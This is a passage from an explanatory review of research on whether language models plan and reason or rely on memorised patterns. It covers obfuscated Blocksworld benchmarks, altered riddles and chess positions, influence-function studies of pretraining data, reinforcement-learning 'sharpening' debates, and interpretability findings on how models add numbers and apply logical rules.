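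GPT-4's plans for the obfuscated problems weren't close to correct, either. The researchers gave its plans to a planning program that repairs faulty ones. On average, the program needed 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plans for ordinary Blocksworld, 15.8 when it started from nothing, and 16.1 when it started from the plans for the obfuscated version, so those plans didn't help.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reports that GPT-4 solved only 10% of obfuscated problems even when the prompt stated which ordinary name each new name stood for. GPT-4 could solve about a third of the ordinary problems, and language models translate well. If it had been able to translate a problem first and then plan, it should have solved about a third of the obfuscated problems too. This is some of the best evidence that GPT-4's planning depended on familiar words.

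The early version of o1 solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and about half of the obfuscated ones. The obfuscated vocabulary had been public for two years and could have entered o1's training text, so the researchers also tested o1 on new random strings, and it solved 37.3%. They had switched to a formal notation for that test, which may explain some of the further drop. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports that o1 fell from 94% to 52% in a second planning domain.

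The PlanBench problems had become too easy to show what later models could do. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new ones, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The PlanBench problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, whereas the new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. The researchers gave each model one attempt per problem and no tools, and they checked every plan with the validator VAL. For the obfuscated version, they replaced all the names with random strings.

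| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planning program | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The performance of GPT-4.1, an ordinary language model, collapsed as GPT-4's had. The reasoning models' performance didn't, and with random strings Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three problems of the competition's winner. Stronger models tended to lose less, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 12%. Some of the models' plans were also very long, including a valid 1,729-step plan from GPT-5 for an elevator problem, though carrying one passenger after another is repetitive.

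The models needed far more computation than the planning programs, which solved many problems in seconds on a single processor. That matters to anyone choosing a planner, but it doesn't mean the models can't reason.

Other recent models differ even more widely. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two on PlanBench's delivery problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved 96.8% with ordinary names and 97.5% with obfuscated ones, while GPT-5.4 fell from 49.3% to 7.3%. These figures are less reliable than Corrêa's because a language model graded the plans, and its scores for the same GPT-5.4 answers to these problems varied by up to ten percentage points. Differences in how much reasoning each model did could also explain much of the gap. Still, a model released in 2026 can evidently depend on names almost as heavily as GPT-4 did.

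### When the model sees through the names

Replacing the words in a problem with random strings leaves its structure intact, and a model may recognise that structure. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning. The model regularly identified four of the eight obfuscated domains. For instance, it worked out that a grid with objects to push must be the puzzle game Sokoban. It never named the other four, which involve making sandwiches, running an elevator, steering planetary rovers and collecting spanners.

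The model solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition had kept the model's score up, the drop should have been far larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

This is good evidence that Gemini wasn't simply recalling what it had read about Blocksworld or Sokoban. But the text a model writes doesn't always describe its computation, so Gemini could have matched a domain to a familiar one without naming it. The two groups also contain different puzzles, and with one attempt per problem, chance can shift a score by several problems. In the delivery domain, Gemini solved four more problems with random strings than with ordinary names.

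Gemini may also have retrieved a method. In Blocksworld it often took every stack apart and then built the goal from scratch, which is a well-known strategy. To apply this strategy to a particular arrangement of dozens of blocks, the model still has to work out which moves to make and keep track of where every block is.

### Half-renamed problems and names chosen to mislead

Two studies from late 2026 found much larger losses than Gemini's, but in older models. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an ordinary language model, on 40 small Blocksworld problems, replacing some or all of the action and relation names with meaningless ones. Qwen solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of the names replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with all of them. Replacing every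 name therefore reduced the number of problems it solved by about two fifths, which is close to DeepSeek-R1's loss in Corrêa's test.

The gradual decline suggests that each familiar name helps a little. If Qwen either recognised a whole problem or failed completely, we would expect its score to drop suddenly at some point and Qwen to solve almost none of the problems after that. Its score instead fell from 27 problems solved to 16, though with only 40 problems the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

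Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that would make a planner fail. They rewarded it whenever a reasoning model produced a bad plan, and a solver confirmed that each renamed problem still had a solution. In Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of problems with ordinary names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the small model's names. In a simpler task, picking up a key and unlocking a door, it solved 83%, 73% and 14%. The names also misled OpenAI's o4-mini, which played no part in choosing them.

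When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the misleading names into ordinary ones, it recovered most of the meanings and then planned well with its own translations. GPT-4 had failed even when the prompt supplied the translation. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore both translate and plan, but had trouble combining the two skills without being told to. On a simple navigation task, it also corrected itself much less often under the vocabularies it failed with.

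Both sides can cite this result as evidence. Renaming the actions would not have affected a planning program, so DeepSeek-R1 clearly doesn't plan the way such a program does. But a model that had only memorised plans for ordinary Blocksworld couldn't have worked out what the unfamiliar names meant from the rules that used them.

### Changing the rules or the numbers

In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested language models on eleven familiar tasks, changing one assumption in each rather than just obscuring the wording. For example, they asked models to add in base 9 instead of base 10, and to judge chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. GPT-4 and the other models did much worse on the altered tasks, but usually better than chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied heavily on procedures that didn't transfer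 to the altered versions.

A drop in accuracy on base 9 addition is weaker evidence against reasoning than it may seem. The method of adding column by column stays the same, but it relies on remembered sums of two digits, and more than half of those are wrong in base 9 or involve a digit that doesn't exist there. For example, 7 + 8 is written 16 instead of 15. Most people would also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, even though they understand addition.

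In 2024 researchers at Apple built a test called GSM-Symbolic by turning school maths problems into templates, so that a program could fill in new names and numbers. Models' scores fell when only the numbers changed, which could reflect memorisation or harder arithmetic. They fell much further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Models often subtracted the five. Harder arithmetic doesn't easily explain this, but the mistake fits a model that has learned to treat every number in a school problem as relevant.

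These two studies tested models that are now obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. Researchers have since applied the same idea to riddles and chess.

### Riddles that have lost their trick

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. Fascendini and colleagues changed the last "Friday" to "Monday", so the riddle no longer needs a trick answer. When they altered 30 riddles in this way, the average score of the nine models fell from about 85% to 51%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% to 30.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%.

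In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there. To test how well each model remembered the original riddles, the researchers gave it the first 40% of each one and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to answer the original correctly and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. Remembering the original seems to have interfered with answering the altered version, since general weakness at riddles would have lowered both scores.

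A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, answering 50.5% of the original riddles correctly and 80.5% of the altered ones. The researchers excluded answers from people who had seen the riddles before, so the participants mostly had little to recall. The comparison therefore shows how the models differ from people without such memories. A person who knew all 30 riddles by heart might also answer "the horse" too quickly.

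The test conditions are another reason not to judge reasoning models by these results. Extended reasoning was off, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, so the models had little chance to notice that a quick first answer didn't fit. A question that ends with "How is this possible?" also suggests to anyone that there is a catch.

### Chess positions that no game would produce

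The rules of chess are the same in every position, but some positions are far more familiar than others. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this difference to vary familiarity without access to the models' training data. They collected 500 positions that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in master games, 500 reached by ten random moves from each side, and 500 with pieces placed on random squares. They then asked the models for the best move in each position, with reasoning set as low as possible.

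| Illegal moves | Well-known positions | After random moves | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The illegal moves are better evidence than the quality of the legal ones. A strange position may be harder to play well, but a bishop moves diagonally in every position. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than random ones, yet they know how a bishop moves in both.

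Claude's figures overstate the problem somewhat. Pleiss and colleagues counted moves in faulty notation as illegal, and these made up 14.4% of all Claude's answers, or nearly half of the answers they counted against it. Hardly any of Gemini's answers had this fault, so its 51.6% is better evidence. The random positions also differ from the others in more than familiarity. For instance, the player to move can be in check, which makes most moves illegal.

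Pleiss and colleagues scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and scored illegal moves as 1,000. More reasoning helped considerably. When GPT-5 went from minimal to moderate reasoning, its average loss fell from about 846 to 299 in the random positions and from about 51 to 12 in the well-known ones. The proportional improvement was smaller in the random positions and took about five times as many tokens, so the researchers suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. But a player who worked everything out from the rules would also need longer in a strange position and would still play it worse. The results show that these models don't reliably apply the rules of chess when they answer quickly, but are weak evidence about what the models do when they think for longer.

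### Right answers from shortcuts

A model can also pass a test of unfamiliar problems for the wrong reason. Melanie Mitchell's group studied this with visual analogy puzzles, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. They asked models to state the rule as well as give the answer. When given the grids as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their stated rules relied on superficial features of the examples more often than people's did. The text represents colours as numbers, so a rule about those numbers might happen to fit every example in a puzzle about shapes.

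When the models received images instead, their accuracy fell sharply, but they still often produced the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone would therefore have underrated the models on images, although it would have overrated them in the first case.

A shortcut of this kind is a general rule, though the wrong one, rather than a remembered answer, since the model has to find it in a puzzle it hasn't seen. Such cases are probably common, but neither the retrieval account nor the reasoning account describes them well.

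### What a drop in score shows

GPT-4 solved 210 Blocksworld problems, but only one when the names were obfuscated. Valmeekam and colleagues argued in 2023 that this pointed to pattern matching, because reasoning "should be robust to name change". The argument is convincing for a drop this large. A little extra difficulty would not explain it, and all five volunteers who tried the obfuscated version succeeded.

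The same inference fails for smaller drops. People, too, accept bad arguments with believable conclusions, and they slow down when familiar words take on new meanings. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer chains of thought for the obfuscated problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. A solver that needs more effort when a problem is reworded may still be solving it by general steps.

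The size of a drop also doesn't measure the share of answers that a model had retrieved. Suppose a solver uses the same correct method for every problem and makes a mistake on 0.5% of steps. It completes 61% of 100-step plans. If unfamiliar names raise the error rate to 0.8%, it completes 45%. It has lost 26% of its successes, the same proportion as GPT-5, although it retrieved none of its plans. A model that recalled a quarter of its plans and worked out the rest could produce the same figures, so we can't tell from a partial drop alone whether a model retrieved some of its answers or reasoned throughout and made more mistakes.

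A very small drop is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 new problems whose names had been replaced with random strings, which it could not have done by only reassembling text about blocks and trucks. This is strong evidence against the view that models only piece together familiar text. The milder view that they retrieve and combine methods remains possible, because all eight domains came from a public competition and the renaming left their structure unchanged.

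Researchers can learn more from how a model fails. A model that works through a problem but sometimes slips should make scattered mistakes, and more of them on longer plans, whereas a model that retrieves should give the answer to a problem it has memorized. The models that treated a plain question about a cowboy as a trick question made the second kind of mistake, and they made it most often with the most familiar riddles.

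## What does training supply: answers, procedures or new skills?

If a model retrieves its answers, the texts it draws on should be in its training data. To find them, researchers need to work out which texts made an answer more likely. Searching for matching words isn't enough, because a text can contain the right answer without having affected the model.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

The direct method is to delete one document, train the model again without it, and see how much the probability of the answer changes. With millions of documents, that would take millions of training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the change without any retraining. For a training document z and an answer q, the influence is

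I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the training penalty, and the gradients ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) list how the penalties on the document and the answer would respond to a small change in each weight. If the two lists are similar, learning the document also makes the answer more likely, and the influence is positive. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average penalty over all training texts curves as the weights change. Its inverse gives more importance to changes that raise this average only slightly. Without H, the formula would be the dot product of gradients in Domingos's kernel.

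Suppose a model with one weight learns the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4. Without the 10, it would learn 2.5, a drop of 1.5. The influence method estimates a drop of 1.2, and with thousands of numbers the estimate would be almost exact. The method is much harder to apply to language models. Their Hessians are far too large to compute, so researchers approximate them. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the penalty, which it rarely has.

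### Methods instead of answers

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared reasoning with factual recall in two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked for two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a simple equation. The researchers used influence functions to rank 5 million passages of pretraining text by their influence on each answer, then looked for the answer in the 500 most influential passages for each question.

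| Answer found in the top 500 passages | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35-billion-parameter model | 30% | 0% |

For the reasoning questions, they counted an answer as found even if its steps were spread over several passages.

The answers to the reasoning questions might have been missing from the 5 million passages. Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of them and found steps of the solution for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in passages that hadn't ranked among the most influential. They found only three such steps for slopes and equations, so we can conclude little from the low figures for those questions and more from the arithmetic ones.

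The influential passages mostly showed how to solve that kind of problem. Code or a formula for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 passages for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Passages that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, even when the numbers differed, while most factual questions depended on separate sets of passages. The formatting of the steps explained part of this overlap, but Ruis and colleagues found little overlap among questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

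This is strong evidence against the idea that these models put together stored solutions. It counts much less against Chollet's version of the retrieval account, on which models retrieve programs, because the models reused a method, the slope formula, which they seem to have learned from texts that stated it.

The sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining text, so the most influential passages may have been outside it. Ruis and colleagues say models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed, but think this unlikely for sums with small numbers. Their calculation also treats attention as fixed and leaves out fine-tuning.

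A more basic worry is that influence functions may not find the right texts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. On average, the sentences with high scores were relevant. But for facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both of the things that the fact connects, and many mentioned only one, such as Paris without France. For one grammatical pattern, an ordinary keyword search did far better than influence functions.

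Ruis and colleagues may therefore have missed some passages that mattered. But they used the same method for both kinds of question, so missed passages could explain the gap only if the method is much worse at finding worked solutions than at finding facts. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't test reasoning, and their models were far smaller.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on the output of simple algorithms before any ordinary text. Adding only a small amount of this data, equal to 0.1–0.3% of the training tokens, consistently improved the models. The data contains no facts about the world or answers to maths problems, so the models must have gained something more general from it.

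### Common tasks and likely answers

If models learn methods from text, they should be better at the methods that appear there more often. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, though neither is harder to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It also succeeded when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed with 7/5 and 31.

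These differences show that practice matters, as it does for people, most of whom can recite the alphabet faster forwards than backwards. More surprisingly, GPT-4's accuracy also depended on what the hidden message was. With one cipher, it decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences but only 13% of those that were unlikely strings of words. Decoding letter by letter should work equally well on both. GPT-4 probably combined an unreliable decoding with a guess about what people tend to write, much as people do when reading bad handwriting.

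McCoy, Yao and colleagues' follow-up study of o1, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), found that the gap in performance between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, though it wrote far more tokens for the second letters. The gap reopened on harder versions of the tasks. Accuracy also still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging on ciphers from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. So o1 could carry out uncommon methods, but it still favoured familiar text when tasks were difficult.

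### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

Kambhampati describes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models as compiling reasoning into retrieval. Other researchers ask whether this training adds anything new to a model or only makes the model more likely to use what it has already learned, an effect they call sharpening.

To find out, they compare a model before and after this training, giving it many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

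1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has only two problems, and training makes the model much better at A but makes it give up on B.

| | A, per attempt | B, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the original, or base, model can solve more of the test problems.

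Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested open models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

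Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its working for the 25 hardest school maths problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, though this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, however, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

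If later training only sharpens an ability the base model already has, that ability came from pretraining. This would not prove that models retrieve, because the base model may have learned to reason there.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) also argue that this training sharpens what a model can already do. They followed a one-billion-parameter model through the training, and its score on school maths rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt per problem and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. Faulty steps also became no easier to distinguish from sound ones using the model's hidden states. But the base model could already solve nearly all the problems in 256 attempts, which left little room for anything new to appear, and the training barely improved it.

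The total number of problems a model can solve can also hide what training adds. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but others stopped being solvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If none of the few attempts at such a problem during training is correct, the model can settle on a wrong approach and stop finding the right one.

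### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task that the base model could not have learned in pretraining. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for instance by removing adjacent duplicates, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B what each function does. Then they hid the definitions and trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that applied two functions in a row, rewarding only the correct final string.

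The model improved on chains longer than any it had practised. Its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, even though the test used functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning. Practice on single functions didn't have this effect. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems didn't either, and never raised its accuracy on chains of three above 2.6%.

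The improvement carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic arithmetic skills for Countdown solved 17% of the three-number puzzles before reinforcement learning on the string task alone, and 35% after it. On chains of five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found.

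Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a new skill. The functions were new to it, but it may already have partly learned how to combine functions, because Llama had been trained on a great deal of computer code, where one function often works on the output of another. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended combinations from two parts to as many as five, but only when the model had seen some combined examples beforehand. Without them, the model didn't improve at all, even though it had the separate skills. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone left accuracy on chains of four string functions below 3%. Models that had first been trained on combined examples started at 40% or more, and reinforcement learning then added at least ten percentage points.

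A head start matters because a model that never produces a correct answer never gets a reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. Two-function problems probably helped Yuan's model because they were easy enough for it to solve a few by chance.

Training on combined skills also helps with more realistic problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes maths problems joined so that the answer to one supplies a number for the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on joined pairs reached 69% accuracy on groups of three, compared with 40% after training on separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

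Entirely new methods are harder to learn than new combinations of familiar skills. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that had practised separate programming skills solved 60–70% of problems that combined them in new ways, up from almost none. It stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

### Shortcuts that the pretraining text did not contain

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe also controlled the pretraining text, which made it easier to tell what was new. They trained a small transformer on an invented system of rules for rewriting strings. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The task was to reduce a long string to a single letter, but on the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed the token limit.

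At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", that did not appear as single steps in the pretraining text. Training therefore gave the model new procedures, but not necessarily conclusions it couldn't otherwise have reached, since the base model already knew the rules and may have lacked only room to use them.

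Such a shortcut turns several steps of working into one, so it closely fits Kambhampati's phrase about compiling reasoning into retrieval. With fixed letters, the model could have memorised each shortcut, so Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits whose variable names changed from problem to problem. The trained model applied two shortcuts correctly in all 42 circuits where the researchers checked them. It also applied a third shortcut in seven of nine circuits, although training had never shown or required it. This shortcut reduces "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, because "Y xor Y" is always false. If the model retrieved anything in this experiment, it retrieved rules containing variables rather than shortcuts memorised for particular letters.

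Pretraining still mattered, because the small transformer developed shortcuts only if its pretraining text had contained enough runs of consecutive reductions. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps wasn't enough.

### When a base model "already" has a solution

Given enough attempts, a base model can produce a correct solution by chance. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell one out, though it would take an astronomical number of tries. Guessing a short answer takes far fewer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. A computer program that passes a thorough set of tests is much harder to guess, so Yue's programming results are more convincing than a maths score based only on final answers.

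Long solutions raise another difficulty. Suppose a base model gets each step right half the time, and training raises this to 95%.

| Chance of solving the problem | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, one attempt | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Base model, 1,024 attempts | 63% | 0.1% |
| Trained model, one attempt | 60% | 36% |

The base model seems to have already had the solution to the ten-step problem, which training only made more likely, but training seems to have created a new ability on the twenty-step problem. Yet the model improved in exactly the same way in both cases. This may partly explain why Yue and Yuan reached opposite conclusions, since Yuan's gap widened only on the longer chains.

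The claim that a solution was already in the base model is informative when the model reaches it in a few attempts, by valid steps, and the answer is hard to guess. If the model needs a thousand attempts, it may be able to produce each step but not combine them reliably. We wouldn't say that a student knew how to prove a theorem if one attempt in a thousand was correct and the student couldn't tell which.

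## Does a model apply rules internally or match remembered cases?

Someone who knows how to add can solve 50 + 51 even if they have never practised with nearby numbers, but someone who relies on remembering similar sums may not be able to. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to test how transformers add.

### A hole in the addition table

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 except the 441 in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. On a grid of all 10,000 sums, with one number along each side, the missing sums form a square hole in the middle. GPT-2 could answer the missing sums near the edge of the hole but failed on those near its centre.

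A lack of training data can't explain this. When the researchers picked the training sums at random, GPT-2 needed only 70% of the grid to get all the others right. With the square removed, it had seen more than 95% of the grid and still failed inside the square. The difference is that a randomly omitted sum nearly always has close neighbours in the training data, while a sum in the middle of the square has none. A model that added column by column wouldn't need neighbours. Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 also failed inside the square, as did GPT-2 when the numbers went up to 500 and the square grew in proportion.

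Writing out the working changed which sums GPT-2 got wrong. It now got 42 + 43 right but failed on 47 + 48, which requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, a step that no training example contained. So the model seems to have stored single steps instead of whole sums. But every sum of two numbers in the forties had been removed from the training data, so GPT-2 had never seen 4 + 4 in the tens column either. It must have applied what it learned about 4 + 4 in the ones column, so it had learned at least a small part of the general rule.

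The experiment is good evidence that these models relied on remembered cases, though they were trained on a single task and most of them were tiny. It shows that the models needed nearby examples, but researchers have to examine a model's internal computations to learn how it uses them.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to split the model's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then followed which features activated which others, and found two parallel paths.

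One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The next candidates are 85 and 105, so the estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer. The model doesn't need to carry a 1, because the estimate settles the tens digit.

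When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. It presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately.

The last-digit path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, as most people's addition does, but the model uses this table in many contexts. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in columns of astronomical measurements and in lists of academic citations. In one list, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Memorising only "36 + 59 = 95" would not explain why the feature affects citation years. Claude's addition therefore uses remembered entries within a procedure that applies to many kinds of text.

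The tracing method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Other computations may be much messier.

### Many small rules, or one rotation

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, including Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They found that the models do arithmetic by combining small contributions from many single neurons, the key-value pairs of the feed-forward layers. Given 226 − 68, one neuron in the 8-billion-parameter model responded because the answer lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to simpler features, such as the first number being even. The model answers 158 because that number gets the most support in total.

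The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do the arithmetic, and 91% of these matched a recognisable pattern. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems it applied to, and by less on other problems. The model had plenty of heuristics even for problems it got wrong, but they gave slightly less support to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums.

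*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found something much more like an algorithm in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B. These models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each dial.

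| Numbers per turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

In principle the last dial is enough, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so the others presumably protect against small errors.

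Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching, replacing GPT-J's hidden state for one of the numbers with a version rebuilt from size and dials alone. The replacement had about 86% of the effect of the real hidden state. They also found that attention brings both numbers to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 produce the position of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles, and they acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods the model uses.

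The two accounts are more similar than they sound. We would expect a neuron that reads the ten-number dial to respond to answers with a particular last digit, such as 5, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of GPT-J's important neurons rose and fell with the periods of the dials. Rotation is a general rule because it treats all numbers alike, but the models don't carry it out reliably. On sums of two numbers below 100, Llama 3.1 8B got 98% right and GPT-J only 80.5%.

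### Finding the rule that applies

A model can store parts of the answer to a sum because the answer never changes, but the answer to a logic problem about arbitrary letters depends on what the prompt states. Suppose the prompt states that A or B implies C, and that D implies E. A is true, B is false and D is true. Is C true? To begin a proof with "A is true", a model has to find the rule about C and the facts it mentions, then choose the fact that proves C.

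*A Implies B* (2024), a study by researchers at Purdue University and Google, looked for these steps in Mistral 7B and in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. In the 9-billion-parameter version, it found four groups of attention heads that work one after another. The first locates the rule in question, the second moves this information to the end of the prompt, the third attends to the relevant facts, and the fourth picks out the fact that the proof needs.

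The researchers then let only 13 of these heads process the real problem and gave the remaining heads activations from a problem with a different question. The model kept about 94% of its usual preference for the right answer. When they left out any one of the four groups, most or all of that preference disappeared.

This circuit resembles a rule far more than a store of cases. It works with whichever letters the prompt uses, and hardly any of it runs until the model has processed the question. Each step is still a lookup, but it draws on the prompt and depends on the result of the previous step. The largest model also had heads that respond to the words "and" and "or". It has to distinguish the two because the same facts can support different conclusions under each. The researchers tested the two smaller models only on "or".

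None of the three models was fully reliable. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma wrote a correct proof about 83% of the time, and the largest model did so 86% of the time on the harder version with both words. The researchers didn't test longer chains of rules.

### From tokens to variables and back

A circuit that handles any letter must in some way treat the letters as variables. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables directly in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model examples of a pattern made of random tokens, such as "lamp river lamp" and "coin grass coin", followed by an incomplete example, "shoe cloud". The pattern is ABA, so the next word is "shoe". With "lamp river river" and "coin grass grass", the pattern would be ABB and the next word "cloud". Llama got 95% of these puzzles right.

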